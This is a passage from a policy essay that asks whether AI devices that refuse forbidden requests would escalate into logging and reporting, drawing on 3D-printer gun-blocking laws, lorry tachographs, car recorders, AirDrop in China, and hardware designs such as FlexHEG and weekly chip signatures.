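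For most harms, only ten violations a year worldwide would be a great success. Legislatures tolerate far more burglary and fraud, which police investigate afterwards. Even for sexual images of children, where no number is acceptable, ten offenders would add very little to the cases police already have, and would hardly justify putting a reporting device in a billion homes.

Ten successes a year are far more serious when the weapon could kill a million people. Suppose each success has a 1% chance of leading to an attack, since the person still needs materials, equipment and skill. The chance of at least one attack that year is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, and over ten such years it is 63%. Refusal still reduces the risk greatly, because 1,000 successes would make an attack practically certain in the first year. But no government would accept a 10% chance each year of an attack on that scale.

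These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 1%. Still, people who disagree about much else agree that biological weapons are the hard case. Kokotajlo thinks misuse by small groups is mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where attack may be easier than defence. In the discussion of *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a reader predicted that without the ban on open-weight models, terrorists would engineer pandemics. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but said that "maybe that's OK", because better defences might prevent the worst outcomes for long enough. That response is startling, but it shows that even a catastrophic harm doesn't convince everyone that every leak must be closed.

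### The device that goes silent

Even if those ten people do matter, a reporting device helps only if it catches them, and the ones who altered their devices are hard to catch this way. An owner who can stop a device from refusing can generally stop it from reporting too. If engineers can protect the reporting function better by building it deeper into the chip, they could usually have protected the refusal in the same way.

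It helps to separate the different people that a government might hope to catch.

| Situation | Refusing device | The device also reports what its detector flags | The device also logs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the request | Blocks it | Blocks it and identifies the owner | Blocks it and leaves evidence |
| The detector misses the request | Lets it through | Lets it through and sends nothing | Lets it through and leaves evidence |
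| The owner has altered the device | Lets it through | Lets it through and sends nothing | Lets it through, with no reliable log |

A report based on the same detector identifies people whom the device has already stopped. This is useful because a refusing device keeps no record, so someone it refuses can try again. If the detector catches 90% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries seven times has a 52% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence must help. A reporting device would give the police a name after the first attempt it detects. This is the best practical argument for reporting, and it applies to people who are determined but not very skilled.

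A complete log preserves evidence of requests the detector missed, so an investigator who already has a suspect could learn what the suspect asked. This would be useful after an attack but would do little to prevent one, and the same logging would record every other owner's private use of their device.

To catch owners who have altered their devices, an authority has to be suspicious when a device stops reporting. It can't notice this unless it knows the device exists, so it would need a register of devices and their owners, kept up to date through every gift, theft and second-hand sale. Each device would also have to make contact regularly, even with nothing to report, and somebody would have to follow up when one didn't.

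Most devices that missed their monthly contact would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. If 1% of a billion registered devices missed it because they were broken, switched off or without internet access, the authority would have ten million to investigate. Even if all ten altered devices were among them, only one in a million would belong to an offender. Waiting for several missed contacts would shorten the list, but devices that were broken or no longer used would stay on it. Computers that were never registered would not appear on it at all.

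An altered device might keep contacting the authority but leave out anything incriminating. To rule this out, the authority would require attestation, which is proof that the device's software is unaltered. But that proof also shows that the device's refusal still works, without revealing what the owner asked. So when refusal fails because people tamper with it, the logical next step is to test for tampering, not to record use. This is a serious gap in the escalation claim, which assumes that the next step must be to watch what people do.

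With a monthly test, owners couldn't keep their computers offline, and the state would know from the register who owns one. But a monthly message confirming that a laptop hasn't been tampered with reveals much less than a copy of its owner's prompts.

A missing report is much more informative when it comes from a data centre. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large sites that their owners could declare, and the equipment to verify them would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. If reports stop coming from a building that uses as much electricity as a town, inspectors know where to go. Reporting can therefore catch violations of a limit on large-scale training far better than violations of a rule about private requests.

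### Whether governments would add it anyway

A government might require devices to report even if reporting catches few of the people it is meant for. Doctorow's explanation is that when a rule fails, it is politically easier to demand a stricter one than to admit that the rule was a mistake. If someone used an altered laptop in an attack, people would call for action, and a reporting requirement would be one way to respond.

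Alexander's essay has evidence on both sides. Controls on Xanax have lasted for decades without turning into general surveillance. But bans on cocaine, as Alexander notes, led to police raids without warning, searches of people in the street and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. To control Xanax, officials watch factories and pharmacies, which are few, have addresses and want to keep their licences, whereas a ban on cocaine applies to millions of people who would rather not be found. A rule about private requests to an AI model would be closer to the ban on cocaine.

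That makes escalation likely enough to take seriously, but this is a prediction about politics, and escalation isn't technically necessary. If people get around the refusals, a government can also make the devices harder to bypass, accept that some people will bypass them, punish offenders afterwards, or make the harm harder to carry out, for example by controlling who can buy dangerous biological materials. Older rules built into devices, such as those for tachographs and photocopiers, are better evidence of which options governments choose.

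### Which limits the claim fits

The premises hold in different combinations for different limits.

| Limit | Must it act on a home device? | Are a few successes intolerable? | Would reports catch those who get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most advanced models | Not at present | Possibly | Yes, in large data centres |
| Releasing new open-weight models | No | Usually not | Not needed, since release is public |
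| Owning more than eight H100s | No, though owners may face inspection | Only if the worst fears about AI are right | Partly, with a register |
| Having a banned model file | Yes, for copies already at home | Usually not | Mostly on unaltered devices |
| Fine-tuning at home | Yes | Depends on the model's purpose | Mostly on unaltered devices |
| Making sexual images of children | Yes | No more than for similar crimes | Mostly careless offenders |
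| Getting help with a weapon of mass killing | Yes | Yes | Mostly careless offenders |

Only the last row has a clear yes in both of the middle columns. For a rule against making illegal images, the escalation claim fails because refusal can prevent most violations and ordinary policing can deal with the rest. For a limit on advanced training, it fails because the limit can be enforced without the owner's device. A legislature could adopt either measure without committing itself to reports from people's homes, though it could add them later.

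For help with weapons of mass killing, there is real pressure to move from refusal to logging and reporting, and it is strongest after an attack. Reports about amateurs who keep trying would still be worth having, but they would reveal little about people who can alter a device, who are probably also the people most able to build the weapon. To find those people through their devices, a government would need the register, the regular contact and the proof of unaltered software for every computer able to run the model.

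The table's first row may also change. If training a dangerous model ever requires only a few desktop computers, the limit will have to cover devices in people's homes, and the argument that exempts them today will no longer apply. Redesigned chips that can't train models would then be the main alternative to monitoring what people do with ordinary chips. The redesigned chips would have to be on sale well before that point, because consumers keep their computers for years.

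## What became of earlier rules built into devices

The escalation claim is partly a prediction about what governments do once people start getting round a rule built into a device. Lawmakers have been putting such rules into lorries, cars and other machines for decades, so some of the prediction can be checked. Two American laws meant to make 3D printers refuse to print guns are the newest example and the closest parallel to a rule about AI requests.

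### 3D printers that refuse to print guns

A 3D printer builds objects from design files, and its owner can download or draw a file for almost anything, including a gun. Home-made guns have no serial numbers, so police struggle to trace them, and people who would fail a background check can make them. American police sent the federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026). The figures don't show how many were 3D-printed.

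About a third of American states already restrict home-made guns, but those laws apply to the people who make the guns. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new law, wants to stop such weapons "at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). The campaign group Everytown supported the law because Californian police are finding more printed guns and gun parts (*LEADING THE WAY*, 2026).

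New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) lists California's law, AB 2047, among the bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September.

Both laws require a detection program to evaluate each design file and clear it before the printer starts the job. The printer is therefore a refusing device whose detector evaluates content, as a laptop's detector would under a rule about AI requests.

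| Question | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What must the printer block? | Guns, their major components, unfinished frames, and parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun | Guns, and devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun |
| Who keeps the list of designs? | A state agency may keep a library | The law names nobody |
| Must the printer keep records or send reports? | Neither required nor forbidden | Neither required nor forbidden |
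| What is the penalty for an owner who disables the block? | None in the sections on printers | None |
| Who or what is exempt? | Gunsmiths with state and federal licences | Printers used only for film and television props |
| When does the ban on sales start? | A year after the state issues its rules | A year after the state issues its rules, if it ever does |

The technical requirements in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also cover computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of a block of material. The state's library of gun designs may include scans of guns that police have seized, and the agency must keep the library from the public. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and the agency then has nine months to write the rules. If the working group finds that blocking isn't feasible, the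 agency doesn't have to write the rules until the group finds that it is. Lieb expects the ban to start in 2029 or later.

New York penalises sellers. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), a member of the gun industry who breaks the ban owes $5,000 for each product. A gunsmith who wants an unblocked printer has to write to the attorney general, who checks both licences before authorising the sale. So although the law doesn't require printers to report on anyone, the state will have a list of the people who may buy unblocked ones. Exemptions from an AI rule would have the same drawback.

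### How California's bill became milder

AB 2047 started out much stricter. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) would have had the state certify detectors, publish a list of approved printers and fine sellers up to $25,000 per violation. They also made it a crime to disable the block intending to make guns. A California Senate committee was still considering that provision after the bill passed the Assembly in May.

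The final version contains none of this. Its ban on sales depends on whether ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards, publishes a standard for blocking technology. California's Department of Justice must check for one every quarter from July 2027. If a standard is published and shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own rules, and the ban starts a year later. A standard published just before the cut-off in July 2029 could therefore lead to a ban as late as 2032. If none has been published by the cut-off, the department can stop checking. The Assembly approved this version by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

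*California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), from the trade publication Fabbaloo, speculates that senators understood the bill wouldn't work but didn't want to vote against preventing gun crime, so they left ASTM to stop it. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible. A weapon and a hand drill can have similar shapes, and a designer could make them even more alike. "Never" seems too strong, since a standard could allow for some errors. A company that sells shape-matching software told Lieb that the technology is ready, but it has a financial interest in saying so.

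Some of the amendments were worse for owners. An earlier draft let people resell printers they had bought before the rules, but the final text has no such exemption. Unless the department adds one, selling an old printer after the ban begins will be illegal.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed both laws. It argues that guns, unlike paper money, have no specific design for a detector to look for. EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that some harmless pipes look like gun parts, so a more aggressive detector would block more lawful objects. Colour copiers have been able to recognise banknotes for decades, and their refusal to copy them has not turned into a system for reporting owners to the police. Many colour laser printers do print nearly invisible dots on every page that identify the machine, but that is a separate feature.

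EFF also objects on privacy grounds. The printer would have to send files to a company's server for checking, or at least contact the server regularly to update its list of forbidden designs. EFF warns that a company could keep scans it was supposed to discard, and that the list could grow to include copyrighted objects or political speech. The final laws don't resolve this objection, because neither requires the check to happen on the printer. If the manufacturer kept the files, a court could order it to hand them over, as one ordered OpenAI to hand over conversations.

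The drafting history is nevertheless evidence against the escalation claim. One draft would have required a block that a technically skilled user could not evade. According to EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), legislators replaced this with a duty to make foreseeable evasion substantially less likely. EFF saw the change as an admission that the technology doesn't work. The change also shows that legislators who badly wanted to stop printed guns were willing to accept that some people would evade the block, and they did not add logs to catch them.

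The rules could change after a shooting with a gun made on a printer designed to block it. California's department may add requirements to the ASTM standard and update them later. The law doesn't expressly prevent the department from requiring a record of rejected files, although a court might decide that this went beyond the law's purpose.

### Lorries: from a paper disc to a radio signal

The printer laws are too new to show what happens after years of cheating, but the tachograph, a recorder in lorries and coaches, has a much longer history. European rules limit how long a driver may work without a rest, and an officer at the roadside can't tell by looking whether a driver has been at the wheel for two hours or twelve. A device that stopped the lorry when the time ran out might leave it in the middle of a motorway. The rule was therefore enforced at first with a logging device, so the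 tachograph's history is evidence only of how logging devices develop.

The original tachograph used a needle to mark a vehicle's speed, distance and periods of driving on a rotating paper disc. Officers stopped lorries to read the disc. Drivers and their employers had good reason to falsify the record, because a driver who skips rest can deliver more goods. The EU introduced digital tachographs in 2006 and updated the rules in 2009, partly to prevent fraud, according to *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph*.

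Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the digital version must store what the paper disc recorded, plus the driver's identity, any faults, and events that may be attempts at fraud. Each driver has a personal smart card, and officers have cards that let them read the records. Newer models also use satellite positioning, originally to record the lorry's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. A 2020 amendment added border crossings and every stop to load or unload.

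The privacy safeguards are fairly strict. Member states may process the personal data only to check compliance with a list of named laws, and the device has to be designed to protect privacy. But legislators can lengthen the list, and the 2020 amendment added rules on posted workers, whom an employer sends temporarily to another EU country. Those rules had little to do with driver fatigue, though the new location records were useful for enforcing them.

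Another change let officers read some of the data without stopping the lorry. Roadside equipment sends a short-range radio request to a passing vehicle, and the tachograph replies. The first models to do this could send 19 items, including the last attempted security breach, the longest power cut and whether someone had driven without a valid card, according to trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries*. Most of these are signs of tampering. The 2020 amendment also allowed the tachograph to report that a driver had exceeded the maximum driving time, so officers could check remotely for excess driving as well as tampering.

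By the definitions used here, this makes the tachograph a reporting device, though a limited one. It sends data only when an officer's equipment requests it, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC Appendix 14* (2016) describes this response as a "pre-filter" for choosing which vehicles to inspect. Officers must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests tampering or misuse. Under the law, as the legislative tracker Parltrack summarises it, a remote reading may "under no circumstance" lead automatically to a penalty for the driver or the company. An officer must stop and inspect the lorry before imposing one.

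The 2020 amendment kept that rule but changed another compromise in the 2014 law, which had given countries 15 years to equip their officers for remote reading. The new deadline was August 2024, about ten years earlier than planned, and some countries missed it. Since 1 July 2026 the limits on driving time have also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys. CORTE's *How to assess the obligation to fit a tachograph in LCVs* (2026) gives officers guidance on this change.

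Tachograph enforcement did escalate over several decades, largely because people cheated, as Doctorow would expect. But lorries are unusually easy to supervise because they have number plates, use public roads and belong to owners with business licences. An officer can see and pull over a lorry whose tachograph doesn't respond to a radio check, whereas a laptop that stops reporting could be anywhere. Lorry drivers are also at work, where people accept more supervision than they would at home.

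Heavy lorries in the EU also carry a refusing device. Since the 1990s they have needed a speed limiter, which stops the engine from driving them faster than about 90 kilometres an hour. The tachograph regulation lets officers use tachograph records to check compliance with the speed-limiter law. This is close to the refusal backed up by a log that the escalation claim predicts, except that the log came first. The tachograph was already in the cab for another reason, so using it to check the limiter cost almost nothing. Governments may be more likely to back up a refusal with a log when a logging device is already in place.

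### Cars: warnings, crash recorders and alcohol

European lawmakers have been less strict with ordinary drivers. Since July 2024 the EU has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car sold there. The system works out the local speed limit from a camera, a digital map or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, it gives a warning, pushes back against the accelerator pedal or reduces the power. The driver can override the system by pressing harder, or switch it off until the next time the car starts.

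This is milder than refusal, because the driver can always carry on. The law also doesn't require the car to report speeding to anyone. Governments already have cameras and police to catch speeding drivers, so they can tolerate a device that many people ignore. The European Commission has to review the car safety rules by July 2027, which would be an obvious time to propose something stricter. The assistance system has been compulsory in all new cars for little more than two years, so it is too early to conclude that it will stay as it is.

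The same EU law requires an event data recorder, a logging device that the driver can't switch off. It saves details such as speed and braking from just before, during and just after a crash. The law forbids it to store the part of the vehicle identification number that would identify the individual car, or anything else that would identify the owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis. An investigator who takes a recorder out of a wrecked car knows whose car it was, so leaving out part of the number mainly protects people once their data is in a larger collection.

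American carmakers installed these recorders without a legal requirement. The federal road safety agency proposed making them compulsory in 2012 but dropped the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new cars already had them. Congress instead regulated access to the data through the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which says the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Other people need that person's consent or a court's authorisation to access it, with exceptions for safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that doesn't identify anyone.

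Congress passed this protection together with an order to study whether the recorders saved enough data. The study led to a rule, adopted in December 2024, that requires recorders to save the 20 seconds before a crash instead of 5 and to take ten readings a second instead of two, or about 20 times as many readings in all. The law on who may read this larger log has not changed. Recording every journey would be far more serious, because a 20-second recording still reveals very little about a person's life and the device usually overwrites it unless there is a crash.

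The American plan to prevent drunk driving is a better test of devices that refuse. In 2021 Congress ordered the road safety agency to require technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving. The technology could measure alcohol directly, monitor how the person drives, or do both. The law doesn't give the police or anyone else a way to stop the car remotely, though critics call the technology a "kill switch". The law also doesn't mention data, so, like the printer laws, it neither requires nor forbids a record.

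The agency was supposed to finish the rule by November 2024 but missed the deadline, having only asked the public for information that January. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to defund the mandate. The mandate remained law, but without a final rule no carmaker had to install anything.

Accuracy is a large part of the difficulty. If Americans start 500 million car journeys a day and the detector wrongly stops one sober driver in 10,000, it would strand about 50,000 people daily, some of them on the way to a hospital. Unlike a wrongly refused AI request, a car that won't start can put somebody in immediate danger. The agency could let drivers override the refusal, as they can with Europe's speed assistance, but drunk drivers would use the override too.

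American courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to install a different device, which won't let the car start until they pass a breath test. These devices usually log the results, and the companies that run them report violations to the authorities. The plan for everyone else involves the same kind of refusal but doesn't require reporting. Reporting on convicted drivers follows a judgment about a particular person, which makes it much easier to justify than reporting on every driver.

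### AirDrop in China

Lawmakers debated the printer and car rules in public, but Apple changed AirDrop with a software update. AirDrop sends files directly between nearby iPhones, not through a company's server, so Chinese internet censors can't filter them on the way. In October 2022 a protester hung banners from a bridge in Beijing calling for the removal of China's leader, Xi Jinping. People then used AirDrop to send similar slogans to strangers.

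Protesters could send files to strangers because iPhone owners could leave their phones open to files from everyone indefinitely. On 9 November Apple released an update that made this setting switch off after ten minutes on iPhones in mainland China. Owners could turn it on again, but a protester on a train would find far fewer phones open. Apple presented the change as a way to reduce unwanted files and extended it to other countries the following month. It did not say whether Chinese officials had asked for it.

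The time limit made AirDrop's open setting less useful to the protesters and to everyone else. The phone didn't examine the slogans, record who tried to send them or tell the police. Unwanted sexual pictures were a real problem on AirDrop, and the worldwide release fits Apple's explanation. But Apple released the change first in China, weeks after the protest, so it's hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence. Whatever Apple's motive, the state benefited from a refusal that nobody could challenge in court.

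In the second episode, Beijing's justice bureau announced in January 2024 that a forensic institute in the city had found a way to identify people who sent files through AirDrop. Someone on the Beijing subway had received a video with what the bureau called inappropriate remarks. The institute examined the recipient's iPhone and found a log with details of the sender, including a device name and hashes of a phone number and email address. The bureau said police used the institute's work to identify several suspects.

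Phone numbers are few enough that a computer can hash them all and look for a match, as it could with well-known model files. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt had warned Apple about this weakness in AirDrop in 2019. Their warning makes the announcement credible, although the bureau may also have wanted to frighten people out of sending such files.

Apple's software kept the details for technical reasons, not to report anyone, but the police later used them as evidence. The record was also on the recipient's phone, so the sender could not delete it. For a logging device on a home computer, what the log contains may matter more than promises about its purpose. The same applies to refusing devices, because ordinary software often keeps error logs. A laptop that blocked a request but saved the prompt in a routine crash report would accidentally become a logging device.

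The weakness in AirDrop was older than Apple's time limit, and there is no sign that the police turned to the logs because people had got round the limit. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that surveillance followed because the restriction failed.

### What the cases have in common

These cases are few and aren't a random sample. Privacy campaigners and journalists write about devices that cause trouble, so a refusal that has worked without trouble for 30 years is easy to overlook. On the other hand, several of the refusals in the table are too recent to have faced much pressure, and governments don't always announce how they use a log. The cases are enough to refute the claim that escalation always happens, but not to estimate how often it does.

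No refusing device became a reporting device because people had defeated it. Nvidia dropped its mining limiter when the reason for it disappeared, and Apple abandoned its photo matching before it reached customers. The clearest escalations, in the lorry and on the iPhone, began with an existing log. Once the information was there, the authorities needed only a new purpose for it or a new way to read it. A refusing device that keeps no records is harder to extend in this way, because someone first has to add logging.

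The table lacks one kind of case that matters for AI, a refusal meant to prevent deaths on the scale of a pandemic. It therefore can't show what a government would do after such a refusal failed.

| Case | Original design | What happened later | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry tachographs | Logging | More data, then remote reading | Escalated |
| AirDrop logs in China | Technical log with no rule behind it | Police used it to identify senders | Escalated |
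| Lorry speed limiters | Refusing | Officers can check them against the tachograph | Backed by an older log |
| American crash recorders | Logging | Longer recordings, with legal limits on access | The log grew |
| European crash recorders | Logging | Compulsory, without the owner's identity | Stayed put |
| European speed assistance | Warning | Drivers can still override it | Stayed put |
| AirDrop time limit | Refusing | Apple extended it worldwide | Stayed put |
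| Banknote detection | Refusing | Some printers separately mark their pages | Largely stayed put |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Refusing | Nvidia removed it | Withdrawn |
| Apple's photo matching | Reporting | Apple cancelled it before release | Withdrawn |
| 3D-printer blocking | Refusing | California weakened its bill before passing it | Not yet in force |
| Impaired-driving technology | Refusing | The agency missed its deadline | Not yet in force |

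## Designs that try to keep refusal from becoming surveillance

Neither printer law forbids a later rule that would make printers record rejected files. A software update could make most computers that can refuse requests record those refusals too. Engineers have designed AI chips meant to make adding such records harder, and legislatures can restrict the practice by law.

### A rule-checker in a sealed case

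The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, an idea of the researcher David Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version as a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. It would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit later updates to the rules, so that no update could order the chips to start reporting.

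The design adds a guarantee processor and a sealed case to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. Its design would be public so that outsiders could look for backdoors. The case encloses both processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests building a fine electrical mesh into the case's walls, with a battery to keep the sensors running when the power is off. If someone drills through the mesh, its resistance changes and the device erases its secret keys. The device could also destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage.

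A regulator might want to know whether a company trained a model with more arithmetic operations than the law allows. Whenever one chip passes a result to another, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt listing how many operations each chip has contributed so far. A single running total could count the same work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and a second adds 1,000 and sends the result back, the total could come to 5,000 instead of 3,000. At the end, the device combines the receipts into one signed statement, such as "fewer than 10^26 operations", and releases only that. The regulator does not see the model, the data or the exact total.

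The same hardware could stop the training when the total reaches the limit, which would make it more like a refusing device. It could also keep a log. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have room for months of records, which, like those in an aircraft's flight recorder, could stay on the device unless someone needs them after an incident. They also suggest periodically updating the detector and running it on old records to find violations it missed, but this would also let a rule-setter apply a new rule to old activity.

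Petrie and colleagues concluded that the original idea is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot observe what its owner will do with an answer, so enforcing some rules would require sending information to somebody. Nobody could trust a new kind of sealed case without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. So even a chip that never reported its use would bring back some of the supervision that Dalrymple wanted to avoid.

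The limit on later rules may be the hardest part. Engineers would have to write a permanent layer of software that recognises any update making the chip "phone home". They would have to define phoning home exactly before the first chip left the factory, and they could not correct the definition afterwards. Petrie and colleagues add that the people with power over the rules might not agree to limit that power. They now think the best way to keep the spirit of the original design is to let owners prove things about their chips, without giving anyone a way to force updates on those chips.

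### Who can change the rules

If the chips do enforce rules, protection against surveillance depends on who can update those rules. Under FlexHEG, a device accepts an update only if enough members of a named group have signed it with their secret keys. The group might be three major powers who must all sign, in which case any one of them could veto a surveillance rule, but the rule would still pass if all three wanted it. If a majority is enough, the majority could also use an update to remove objectors from the group, because Petrie and Aarne allow updates to change who approves later ones.

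Updates would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip would stop working unless its owner installed the next one. Otherwise, owners could avoid a stricter rule by not updating. But the expiry date also gives the approvers the power to stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that secretly frees its own chips from the controls, then withholds its signature to shut down its rivals' chips. One remedy is to let a majority extend the existing rules, although with three approvers, any two could still refuse an extension to pressure the third.

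Another remedy is a permanent set of minimum permissions, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules had expired would revert to these permissions instead of stopping. They might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world. But because the permissions can't be withdrawn, nobody could reliably fix a mistake in them.

None of these designs is ready. In April 2026, Ansari classed FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. A year earlier, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a $10 million to $100 million project could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fitted existing machines easily. If manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips, those chips would take about four to eight years to replace older ones in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne also think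 states can probably break into the best sealed cases available today.

### One signature for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a much simpler refusal in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025). Industrial-scale AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every chip. If AI seemed about to cause a catastrophe, the bodies could stop signing, which would halt most of the world's AI computing for a year or two.

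The issuer of a licence for one identified chip learns when that chip is in use and can refuse it while approving the one beside it. The weekly signature in Buterin's proposal is public and works for every chip. An owner can copy it from a website or a friend and carry it to the chip on a memory stick. The three bodies learn nothing about who used it, and they cannot cut off a newspaper or an opposition party without cutting off everyone else.

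The signers might give the signature privately to a few favoured users, though a single leak would unlock every chip. To guard against private sharing, Buterin suggests that the chips could also demand proof that the signature has appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep copies of.

Using the same signature for every chip also has drawbacks. A pause would stop a hospital's data centre along with a reckless laboratory's, and nobody could switch off just a particular batch of smuggled chips. *International Security Applications* gives a good reason to want that ability, since a government might claim to have lost chips it had really moved to a secret site. Buterin accepts some leakage, aiming to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99%. Meeting that target doesn't require finding every chip, so there is less need for a register.

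The chip also has to track the current week, even while it is switched off. If it counted only its own running time, an owner could leave it off for half a year, collect 26 signatures and use them during a pause. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for licences in general and mention usage reports as a possible remedy, but those would turn a refusing device into a reporting device. A protected clock with its own battery would solve the problem without reports.

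Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise for rules about location, in which a chip would time a message to a trusted server without identifying itself, work out roughly where it was and run only in permitted countries. But they admit that the authority could tell its servers to ignore any chip that didn't identify itself, which would end the owner's anonymity without any change to the chip's hardware. Buterin's scheme protects anonymity better because the chip doesn't need to send requests to anyone.

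A related idea would require several parties to sign before a large training run can start. Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest category. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would sign or what should happen if a signer failed to respond.

### What a zero-knowledge proof could add

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you show a red ball and a green ball to a colour-blind friend who can't tell them apart. Your friend puts both behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

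With computers, a zero-knowledge proof is usually a file that anyone can check. An owner could prove that a known program, run on secret data, gave a particular result. In principle, a laptop could produce a proof that an approved filter had passed every answer in a list, without revealing the answers. FlexHEG's signed statements have a similar effect, but they depend on trusting the sealed case rather than on mathematics, and anyone who extracted the key could sign false ones.

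This kind of proof would be especially useful for exemptions. A doctor who needs a blocked medical answer could prove to the device that they are on the medical register without revealing their identity. The authority would not gain a list of people who had asked for exemptions, whereas New York will gain one of gunsmiths who want unblocked printers. Google has released software that uses such proofs to confirm a person's age.

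The proofs are harder to use for large AI computations. Ansari cites Shavit's judgment that they are too inefficient to check training runs, which is why Shavit's scheme relies on computers that both sides trust. The proofs also cover only the computation that the owner submits, so a person could prove that one laptop had followed the rules while using another to break them.

The method also doesn't limit what a government may ask. It could demand proof that nobody had used a laptop to write about a strike, and an owner who could not supply it would become a suspect. Even questions that are harmless individually can together reveal a private figure. A regulator could soon work out a total by repeatedly asking whether it was above or below some number. A device that has to send such proofs to an authority is also still a reporting device.

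### Barriers a legislature could add

The simplest legal protection is a ban on keeping or sending any record of what the device blocks. The ban would have to cover crash reports and other routine files. Parliament could repeal it, but the police would then find no records from the years when it was in force. A rule that police need a warrant to read a log is weaker in this respect, because repealing it would also let them read old entries without one. American courts could overturn that repeal under *Riley*, but the protection would then depend on how judges interpret the constitution.

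Publishing the block list would let people see when a rule-setter adds a political slogan to it, but it would also let offenders test their images against it. A government could instead publish only the categories and a single fingerprint of the whole list, and have independent groups certify the entries, as Levy and Robinson proposed for abuse images. Owners could then check that their device had the same list as everyone else's. But a legislature can authorise secret additions. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption in Britain after newspapers reported that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. British law forbids companies to reveal such orders.

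Expiry dates, which make legislators vote again to keep a rule, sometimes work, but slowly. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions, including the power that the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

What the device does on that date also matters. A FlexHEG chip stops working when its rules expire, so political deadlock hurts the owner. A laptop could instead switch off its detector and work as an ordinary computer again, which would put pressure on the people who want to keep the rule to get it renewed.

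Outside auditors could check each update before devices accept it. Apple has used a form of this for its own servers since 2024, when iPhones began sending certain AI requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log, which researchers can inspect. A similar check on a laptop would make it hard to send a special update to one person. It would stop an update that openly added surveillance for everyone only if the auditors also had the power to reject it.

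| Barrier | What a government could do by law alone | What it would need to change on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on keeping or sending records | Repeal it | An update on an ordinary laptop, or new hardware if the detector has no connection to storage or a network |
| Warrant for reading a log | Drop the requirement, within constitutional limits | Nothing, if the authorities can already open the log |
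| Published block list | Allow secret entries | An update, if the device checks its list against the public one |
| Expiry date | Renew the rule | New hardware, if the chip permanently switches off the detector on a fixed date |
| Outside audit of updates | Order auditors in its own country to approve | New hardware, if the chip also requires signatures from auditors abroad |

An ordinary laptop has plenty of storage and an internet connection, so a government could remove most of these barriers with a new law and a software update. Only hardware that cannot save or send what the detector finds, and that rejects updates, would make a government wait for people to buy new machines. That could take years, which would give voters and courts time to object, but a faulty detector couldn't be fixed in that time either.

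### The objections and the designers' replies

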